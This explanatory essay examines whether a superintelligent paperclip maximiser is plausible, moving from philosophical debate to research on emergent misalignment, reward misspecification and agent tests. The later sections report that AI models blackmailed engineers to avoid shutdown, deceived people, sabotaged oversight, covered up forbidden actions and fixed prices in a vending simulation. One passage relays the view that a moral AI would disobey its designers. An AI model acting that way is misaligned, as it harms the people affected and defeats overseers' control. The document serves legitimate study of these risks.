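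One might try to repair the argument by using instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon reply that superhuman machines of this kind already exist and threaten nobody. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, takes only the board into account. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond its "frame", the set of things it treats as relevant to its problem. Omohundro describes a chess computer that does this when it works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would improve its play. It might then move on to its opponents' psychology and eventually to killing everyone.

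People also change frames, sometimes for reasons other than winning. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out his orders and stay alive, with a general, who has to decide which battles are worth fighting. They ask why a machine that could look beyond the game and notice the power supply would not go a little further and consider whether winning was worth it.

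Müller and Cannon see four ways a superintelligent machine might keep pursuing a trivial goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect without ever revising a goal, or revise its goals and still not act on the new ones. They find all four hard to believe of a general intelligence, because human beings sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

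Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved Go program. On the standard account, it can think that it will not win if somebody turns it off, that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it supposedly cannot think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that some things are more important than Go, or that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon list four thoughts the machine can supposedly have and ten it cannot, and call the line between them arbitrary.

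They consider two assumptions that might save the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. But then, they say, people who warn of extinction can only call it a risk according to their own ethics, and cannot discuss it with someone who would welcome it. The second is that the machine might see what is right but have no motive to do it, which they think would need a separate defence. They still accept that a powerful machine with merely instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

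### Häggström's reply

Häggström goes through the same four options. A superintelligence surpasses people in every ability that matters, so it must be able to reflect on its goals. It must also act on its goals, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal. People do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a more intelligent machine would do it even more, but the answer could also depend on the machine's design. He argues for the remaining option, that the machine would reflect on its goal but almost never revise it, because it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips the change would bring.

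He then finds an ambiguity in the list of thoughts. A thought might be open to the machine in the sense that it can consider whether the thought is true, or that it can come to believe it. A superintelligence can consider any thought that people can, but greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to believe because they are false, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans would not change the number of wins, the killing has zero utility, and the claim that it has negative utility is false.

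This works only if the machine interprets "negative utility" in terms of its own goal. A machine that understood English would know that people who call the killing bad are not talking about Go, and that they are right by their own standards. To avoid this problem, Häggström rewrites the claim so that it doesn't depend on the machine's goal. Killing all humans would involve more violations of the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could accept both statements and reply that it cares about Go. This answer is more convincing, and it also applies to the charge of triviality. The maximiser can agree that its goal is trivial by every standard people have proposed and still continue making paperclips.

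*Moral zombies* (2021), which argues that algorithms are not moral agents, uses a chess program to illustrate the difference between knowing that a goal is trivial and minding that it is. A program that thought its work frivolous might lack the skills to become a philanthropist, but it could at least shut itself off in protest. A paperclip maximiser that knew its goal was trivial would keep running, because shutting itself off would stop it making paperclips.

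Häggström's reply also explains why the list of thoughts is divided where it is. The machine considers a wider range of things whenever doing so might help it win. It would therefore consider a power cut but not the honour of winning by superior play, because only the power cut would affect its number of wins. Several of the thoughts ruled out for the machine combine a fact with a value judgement. The machine would know that stabbing someone hurts them, and might use that knowledge, without concluding that it should avoid stabbing people. The "should" in its plan to kill all humans means only that the plan leads to more wins.

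Häggström therefore has the stronger case on the logic of the argument. Instrumental intelligence can be broad enough to cover physics, politics and moral philosophy, and both premises hold when it is understood in that broad sense. He is less convincing about human beings. He suggests that people revise their goals because they are confused about what they want, whereas the maximiser is clear about what it wants. He gives the drug addict who robs his poor old mother as one of the closest human approximations to the maximiser's dedication, but few people would say that the addict has a clearer view of things than his mother. Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes seem to improve their goals by thinking about them, and a machine whose goals were as unsettled as a person's might do the same.

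In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that a rational machine need not guard its goal. Being rational about means, in their view, requires an agent to take suitable means only to the goals it currently has. If a woman training for a marathon loses interest and then stops training, she has not neglected the means to her goal, because running the marathon is no longer her goal. They conclude that an agent is not being irrational about means when it abandons a goal.

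The timing argument makes little difference to a pure maximiser, which would still want paperclips when it decided whether to give up its goal. But many intelligent agents are less single-minded, and the argument undermines the assumption that skill at planning alone would lead them to protect their goals. If their goals did drift, the argument gives no reason to expect the new ones to be better.

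### If there are moral truths

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If moral realism is right, a maximiser that saw nothing wrong with turning people into paperclips would be making a factual mistake, like getting the melting point of steel wrong. Some realists therefore expect a superintelligent machine to conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and to change its plans.

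Häggström explains that moral realism alone would not be enough to make the machine give up its goal. The machine must also be able to discover the moral truths, which might be beyond the reach of any evidence it could collect, and they must motivate it to act. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging something to be right necessarily motivates one, at least somewhat, to do it. Slight motivation would not be enough, since the desire for paperclips could outweigh it. Häggström uses the term "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the full set of conditions, under which moral truths exist and every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them and act on them. He remarks that a universe that met these conditions would be beautifully benign, because its laws would ensure that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter worked for the good.

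*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It says that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, humans and AI systems have "a decent chance" of agreeing about them, though this isn't certain because nobody knows exactly how either would discover them. It adds that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would disobey instructions that conflicted with those values.

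Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among those who work on the foundations of ethics, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, some 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, in Dung's view, realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser need not be either.

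Dung then argues that the strong version would not help even if it were true. He considers the amoralist, a person who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good moral advice but feels no pull to follow any of it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that an amoralist who calls something wrong isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong, and may only be repeating what others call wrong. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it had never made a genuine moral judgement, but not that it would have stopped.

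A moral realist could insist that a mind unable to make genuine moral judgements must lack some knowledge and so is not superintelligent. That may be a fair use of the word, but withholding it from the machine would not make the machine any less dangerous to people.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes a test for whether a machine has an ethics of its own or one imposed by its engineers. To pass, the machine must be able to derive moral principles for itself, intend to do what they require, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu compares Deep Blue, which applied its designers' rules at great speed, with AlphaGo, which found strategies that professional players went on to study. The test concerns what a machine can do, so it does not require consciousness. A maximiser might have the skill to work out a moral theory as original as AlphaGo's strategies and still fail, because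 it would not intend to follow the theory. Lu doesn't predict whether any machine will pass, and argues that theories built around human morality, including moral realism, may need substantial revision before they fit machines.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

Bostrom also answers the realist by distinguishing superintelligence from full rationality. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays can plan superbly even if his indifference is irrational. Likewise, even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and obey, a superintelligent machine could disregard them if it lacked some faculty needed for full rationality but not for planning.

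The reply has a weakness, since a mind that lacks a faculty most thoughtful people have is an odd candidate for a superintelligence. The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), adds that the man in the example is not a good planner either. He draws on the philosopher Sharon Street, who worked out how such a person, whom she calls Hortense, would live. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. But on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan and try to escape them.

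Petersen thinks Hortense is better described as changing her final goal twice a week. Bostrom himself says that a good planner tries to prevent such changes. Street also describes a coherent version, a creature whose psychology changes every week so that on Tuesdays it feels pain but does not mind it. It can ignore Tuesday's pain in advance because the pain will not distress it when it comes.

Petersen's criticism weakens Bostrom's example more than his claim. Hortense plans badly because what she wants on Monday conflicts with what she will want on Tuesday. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips just as much every day, and no later version of it will try to undo its work. If its goal is irrational, that must be because of what the goal is about, and an agent can have such a goal without planning any worse.

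### The case for an ethical superintelligence

Many people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine experiments with 3,895 participants. In two of them, participants rated an AI system comparable to current models, read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality, and rated it again. Those who read only that it had become more intelligent also rated it as more moral. They considered it more dangerous too, so their opinion of it had not improved in every respect.

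Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to the effort companies put into training systems to behave well, and warn that people who credit intelligence itself will trust the wrong machines if that effort stops. Their experiments show what people believe about machines but don't settle whether the belief is true. Several philosophers have argued that it is.

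The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive ethics from consistency. He argued that every agent needs freedom to pursue its goals, whatever they are, so it must claim a right to freedom, and it would contradict itself if it denied other agents the same right. The AI researcher Mark Waser has applied this kind of reasoning to machines. But a maximiser that needs its freedom, and will fight to keep it, doesn't have to claim a right to it, just as a thief can want to keep his loot without believing he is entitled to it.

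Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters as evidence and learning to notice what matters morally may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its mind, which would make a brilliant paperclip maximiser unlikely, though still possible. Dung replies that Railton connects two abilities, and that a machine can be highly responsive to moral features without caring about them. He adds that engineers can already train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose, including a meaningless one, but he leaves open whether this will remain true of systems that can handle every kind of real-world task.

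Petersen makes the most detailed case, largely from claims Bostrom accepts. He first shows that the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is much vaguer than it looks. It leaves open whether to count staples, clamps, paperclips 20 nanometres long, paperclips that would snap at first use, or paperclips in a computer simulation. It also leaves open whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

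But learning a final goal seems impossible. If the machine corrects its goal to meet some standard, meeting that standard was its real goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the machine could seek coherence by adjusting its beliefs and desires until they support one another, without treating any of them as beyond question. He thinks people do this all the time. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money, he seems to have learned something about what is worth wanting, and most readers think he is better for it.

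Petersen then considers the machine's identity. A program can copy itself or split in two, so it has no sharp way to distinguish its own future self from a descendant. A shared goal links them, in a chain that includes the human designers near its start. To find out what counts as a paperclip, the machine would therefore consult the designers' purposes and learn that they wanted paperclips people could use. The designers' goals are in turn linked to those of other people. A machine that followed the chain far enough would be trying to reconcile everyone's goals with its own, and Petersen thinks that this "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

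The argument is strong at the start, since nobody has ever written down a complete definition of a paperclip. The step from the machine's goal back to its designers' purposes is weaker. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, but hardly anyone decides how many children to have on that basis. A machine could likewise study its designers' purposes as part of its history without adopting them. It would cooperate with its copies because they share its goal, which gives it no reason to cooperate with people who have other goals. A coherent set of goals also need not be good. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

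Petersen also allows for an exception, in which engineers specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, and the machine has nothing to learn about its goal. If such a simple goal were enough to drive a superintelligence, he admits, "we would still be in serious trouble". He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical.

Häggström thinks this kind of uncertainty should lower anyone's estimate of the danger, but not to zero. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and then accepted Petersen's figure would lower it to 7 per cent. Even this reduction assumes that an ethical machine would spare people.

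Müller and Cannon concede that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, though they don't advocate it. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible. A machine that obeyed it would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second, and human brains are far from that arrangement. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the rest of the accessible universe. But people would have to build that exception into the machine, because one that simply did what was best by this morality would convert the Milky Way too.

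## Does a mind trained on human culture take on human values?

A language model picks up human values from the text it learns from, including those of villains. Later training strongly affects which of these values govern its behaviour.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers first train to predict human-written text, and then usually train further to act as an assistant or agent. The paperclip maximiser, by contrast, already has the goal of making paperclips when it starts learning from human writing.

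### Text first, goals second

At the start of training, a language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. It receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program checks which token the author actually wrote and adjusts the numbers to make that token more likely next time. The size of the penalty is

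loss = −log P(next token | text so far)

A model that gives the right token a probability of one in a thousand receives about ten times the penalty of one that gives it one in two. Over billions of documents, the model learns spelling and grammar from these penalties, and eventually metallurgy and manners. It has to represent something about grief to predict how a letter about a demolished shrine continues. Training at this stage doesn't reward it for saving a shrine or for making anything.

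In the second stage, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people's opinions of its answers or from an automatic test, such as whether a computer program runs correctly. Developers can use this stage to give the model goals it would not have learned from text prediction alone. The systems scientist Francis Heylighen points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people could never judge enough answers to teach a machine language and general knowledge from nothing, so most of what a model knows has to come from predicting text.

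Unlike the maximiser, which has U, a language model has no separate place for a goal. The same parameters store its knowledge of steel and whatever inclines it to help a customer buy some, so training that changes one can also change the other. Anyone who wanted to turn a language model into a paperclip maximiser would start with a system that had already absorbed many other purposes.

### Heylighen's argument from relevance

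Heylighen thinks this makes the paperclip story highly unrealistic. He starts with a planner that has knowledge and a final goal but no sense of what matters along the way. To be sure of choosing well, it would have to follow every possible course of action to its end and score the results. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to examine, more than the number of particles in the universe. Running a factory is much harder to plan than a chess game, because nobody can list everything that might happen next.

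Heylighen calls this difficulty the frame problem, a term that first had a narrower meaning. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces it to the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who asked how a program could deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned it into a general puzzle about thinking, which he illustrated with a story about a robot that has to fetch its battery from a room containing a bomb. The robot works out that pulling the battery out on a wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is still deducing similar consequences when the bomb goes off.

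Animals avoid the robot's fate because they care about some things and ignore the rest. A bird spits out a bitter berry without estimating its chance of being poisoned. Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's name for such mechanisms, "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection by rejecting bad actions before they kill the animal. Pain and fear serve this function in many animals, and beliefs and social norms also serve it in people. On this view, a mind needs values to pick out what is relevant, and without them it could not reason powerfully because it would never finish considering its options.

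Language models face the same explosion of possibilities. If an answer has 500 words and each comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. The model picks one plausible word after another rather than considering every answer, and what counts as plausible depends on what people have written. Heylighen argues that because most authors express views their readers would accept, a model learns their values along with their facts. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably continue with "morally wrong", and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport".

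He then imagines asking a very intelligent language model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. The model might investigate new molecular techniques, including some that could in principle turn living tissue into paperclips. But he puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero, because the idea is so alien to the knowledge and values in its training text. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He adds that the frame problem would return if a company forced such a model to judge everything by the number of paperclips. The model would have to list everything that might get in its way, including hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and work out how to deal with each.

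### What the argument leaves open

Any mind needs a way to ignore most things, as Heylighen says, but that filter doesn't have to consist of human values. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) uses larger figures for chess, 35 possible moves per turn over 80 turns, and arrives at about 10¹²³ sequences. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this to about 10⁶¹ in the best case. It stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered, and the only value it needs is a preference for winning.

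Even 10⁶¹ is far too many sequences to search, so strong chess programs also learn to recognise promising positions. This gives them a very good sense of what is relevant to winning at chess, but not to anything else. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn which ores, suppliers and officials deserve its attention. Like a human factory manager, it would not need a complete list of obstacles, and Yudkowsky's "bounded" maximiser is allowed to miss good plans.

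Heylighen accepts that extra computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems. He expects it to help much less with societies, markets or the weather, where reliable information is limited. If he is right, a paperclip maximiser might fail to take over the world, but a machine built to promote human welfare would have the same trouble carrying out its plans.

Heylighen's prediction about human flesh also depends on what the model has been asked to write. A language model estimates which words are likely in a given context. Corpses are a very unlikely raw material in a business plan, but they might be a likely one in a horror story about a factory. Heylighen himself mentions one exception, that models may have been trained on commentary about Bostrom's thought experiment.

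Even if every language model shared the values of decent authors, that would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible minds, because developers could build other kinds. Heylighen's argument is more useful for judging how likely people are to build a paperclip maximiser with current methods. A system that learns from human writing starts with a strong tendency to do what people would find sensible, and a designer who wanted a maximiser would have to overcome that tendency.

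Heylighen thinks language models have "acquired preferences" rather than values like people's, because they have no life to maintain and therefore nothing at stake. He also sees no reason for them to want power. He makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves with variations. The agents that spread best would become the most common, and over many generations their goals could come to conflict with people's, even if the original agents had been trained on human culture.

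### Agents that plan in ordinary language

A related argument concerns AI agents that use a language model to carry out long tasks. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini describe agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, and repeatedly call on a language model to decide what to do next based on them. They argue that such agents are easier to align than agents that learn a goal from rewards, because people can state the goal in words and read the plan before the agent carries it out.

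This works only as long as the written plan is the one that guides the agent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that the company's recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its notes therefore show less of how it reached its decisions, which makes it less certain that the written plan is the one guiding it. The language model that interprets the stored goal also has its own tendencies, which may be bad.

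### A library with villains in it

Human writing includes condolence letters and fraudulent emails, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue both. Writing a convincing line for a swindler does not make the model dishonest, just as a crime novelist need not be a murderer. But a novelist has a life outside the book, while a language model produces the swindler's lies and the assistant's honest answers with the same network, by similar steps. Many researchers therefore describe the first stage of training as teaching the model many characters, and the second as getting it to play one of them, the helpful assistant.

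In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model's character can change easily. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) recounts the experiment and extends it.

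Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. They asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and looked for answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained to give incorrect advice only about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way.

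The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the fine-tuning was not simply undoing that training. It also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a different model for bad answers. A reward is a single number and cannot describe a villainous character, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something already in the model.

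They searched for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into simpler patterns, called features, that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the bad training. They then artificially strengthened each one to see how the model's answers changed, and found ten that strongly influenced its misbehaviour. The most powerful was most active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Many of the other nine were related to sarcasm or fiction.

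Wang and colleagues propose that a model can reduce its errors on the bad examples by becoming more like a character who would give such answers. The model's reading associates that character with many other kinds of wrongdoing, so it takes those on too. Readers connect bad advice about brakes with robbing a bank, though the two have no logical connection, because in the stories people tell, someone who would deliberately give a driver dangerous advice would probably do other terrible things.

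If values come in bundles like this, it is harder to turn a language model into a paperclip maximiser by fine-tuning it. Developers who train it to be ruthless about paperclips may change much of the rest of its character, and might end up with a model that is malicious in general. The maximiser of the thought experiment would be cruel only when cruelty led to more paperclips.

The bundles can also make misalignment easier to reverse. When the researchers fine-tuned the misaligned programming model on 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to programming, lowered the rate to 0.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be much harder to remove. In a separate test, models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become malicious in general,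 but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### How tidy are the bundles?

Later experiments support the idea that these characters come from human writing, but they also complicate it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models whose weights are public. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to those features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

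More surprisingly, fine-tuning a model on those stories did not reliably make it misbehave, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers based on the same material did. A model can evidently be trained on a great deal of text about villains without behaving like one, but the risk is much greater when it is trained to answer people as a villain would. To produce a well-behaved assistant, developers may therefore gain more from checking the examples in the second stage than from removing *Macbeth* from the training text.

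Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from harmful fine-tuning is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions terribly and others quite well. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. This fits the view that fine-tuning brings out tendencies the model already has.

*Persona-model collapse* is another possible explanation for part of the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may both push the assistant towards a darker character and make all the characters the model can play simpler and harder to tell apart. A model in that state would have lost some of its understanding of people, whereas the paperclip maximiser is supposed to understand them perfectly.

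The bundles are not always consistent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then tested how the resulting models behaved and how they described themselves. Some behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. Human culture includes many wrongdoers who think well of themselves, so models may still be borrowing whole characters. But the results do mean that asking a model about its values is a poor way to find out what they are.

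### Teaching Claude why

If a small amount of bad training can spoil a model's character, a small amount of good training might improve it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They began with a known failure, in which several companies' models, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

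The researchers concluded that training had not taught Claude to blackmail people. Its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered situations where it could act for itself, for example by sending emails. They think the model, faced with an unfamiliar situation, treated it as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs tend to do in such stories. As evidence, they report that the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So the blackmail may have come from human culture, particularly science fiction.

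The researchers first tried to correct this by training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation. In tests that gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on new examples, in which the assistant also thought about its values and explained its choice, reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

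The most efficient training data was quite unlike the tests. It showed an assistant giving careful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of it worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests, and reduced misconduct to about 1 per cent. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, misconduct was 19 per cent.

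Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs behave by training it on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behaved admirably. None of the stories was written to match the tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, though that round was itself meant to make the model harmless.

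These results support Heylighen's view that models absorb values from text, although an AI wrote this text to counteract what people had written about AI. They also leave some doubt about how thoroughly models absorb those values. After the training, the model still answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thought than when they asked what "you" think, as if Claude were a role it had not fully adopted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did.

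In a more pessimistic update, which Anthropic published seven months later, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues chose their best methods from many attempts and never said that most training generalises well. But Lindsey's judgement covers more capable models and a wider range of behaviour, so it better indicates how reliably developers can now give a model good values.

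Some evidence is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best corrections also worked on a test that the agents had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Someone worried about paperclip maximisers would most want to see that test, because this kind of training is the most likely to give a model a narrow goal.

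Good behaviour in present models does not settle what future ones will do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, writing as evhub (2025), considered most of the language models of the time "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a typical human would want. But Hubinger remained very worried about later systems, for reasons the essay explains.

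### Mistaking means for ends

A machine can also go wrong by learning from people's choices, even if the people are decent and the machine observes them closely. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

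Many systems learn a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, from choices like Alice's. Marklund and colleagues describe a function that mixes up means and ends in this way:

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

Here r is how good a situation is in itself for the person, and V measures how much good it can be expected to lead to. The machine learns r̂, which should be the same as r. The number β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the machine has confused the two. (The full definition also allows for a change of scale or starting point, which makes no difference to the machine's choices.)

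A little confusion can do a lot of harm. Suppose a town holds a festival once a year. The festival is worth 100 points to the townspeople, a rehearsal is worth minus 1 because it is dull, and every other day is worth 0. A machine that understood this would arrange one rehearsal and one festival, for a total of 99 points a year.

Now suppose the machine has wrongly learned to give each rehearsal 5 points, because people always insist on having one. It scores a normal year at 105 points, but a year with a rehearsal every day at 1,825. It therefore cancels the festival and makes everyone rehearse every day for ever, and the town loses 365 points a year. Only one of the machine's values is wrong, and the error is small compared with the value of the festival.

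Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simple world with three states. However slight the confusion, if the thing people really want is valuable enough and takes long enough to recur, the machine will settle permanently on the unpleasant step before it, which is the worst possible policy for people. They also show how the confusion can arise. In a common training method, people compare short samples of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only how good each sample is in itself. If they instead judge where each sample leads, and each sample is a single step, the machine will learn V instead of r, even with unlimited data. With longer samples, it learns a mixture of the two.

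The clearest real case is an earlier experiment in which researchers trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward function learned from people. To finish the level, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. It learned that being high on the ladder was good, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist the urge for a minute, so the AI might learn to value these short successes and never move on to a cure, which would end them. A company that noticed the problem would correct it, but the same mistake might then appear somewhere else.

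Marklund and colleagues mention that natural selection may have turned means into ends in humans too, by giving them desires for food and play. These desires are now among the things people value most, so a means that becomes an end isn't always a loss to the creature that has it. The town's endless rehearsals are a loss because the people who have to attend them still want the festival.

Nearly everyone who buys paperclips wants them as a means to something else. A machine trained only on an office supplier's order books might infer that people want paperclips for their own sake, and try to provide as many as possible. A language model is trained on enough text to learn what paperclips are for, but that knowledge would prevent the mistake only if developers used it when deciding what to reward.

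## Do real AI systems use what they know about people to serve a narrow goal?

Some do, at least in simulations. When researchers tell current AI agents to make as much money as possible from a vending machine, several of the strongest lie to suppliers, fix prices with rivals and avoid paying refunds. They have learned from human writing how people bargain and make promises, and they use this knowledge to make money. But people chose the goal for them, and the agents pursue it less consistently than a paperclip maximiser would.

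### Asking a model what it would do

The easiest way to look for this behaviour is to describe a situation to a language model and see what it writes. *InstrumentalEval*, a test subtitled *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, contains prompts meant to elicit behaviours that would help achieve almost any final goal. They cover evading shutdown, running extra copies of oneself, hacking computers, deceiving people, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to have the right goals. A second language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested.

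In a public re-implementation of the test, the grader found the behaviour in 53.9 per cent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. The rate was 95 per cent for answers about shutdown and zero for those about deception. These percentages fit a set of 76 prompts, 41 of which produced the behaviour.

With the original code, GPT-4o pretended to have the right goals in 64 per cent of the relevant answers, compared with 36 per cent in the re-implementation. That category seems to contain only 11 prompts, so the difference is between seven answers and four. The total would hardly change, from 43 to 41, so the overall rate is more trustworthy than the rate for any one kind of behaviour.

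GPT-4o also graded its own answers in these results. A model that doesn't recognise a deceptive plan when writing it may not recognise it when grading either. The test records only what a model writes, so a model that describes how it would avoid being switched off may just be continuing the story the prompt began.

### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. Andon Labs tells the model to maximise profits and its bank balance, and that only the final balance counts. The model finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. One run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

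The simulation resembles the early part of the paperclip story, when the machine still has to deal with people who can refuse it. The bank balance takes the place of the paperclip count.

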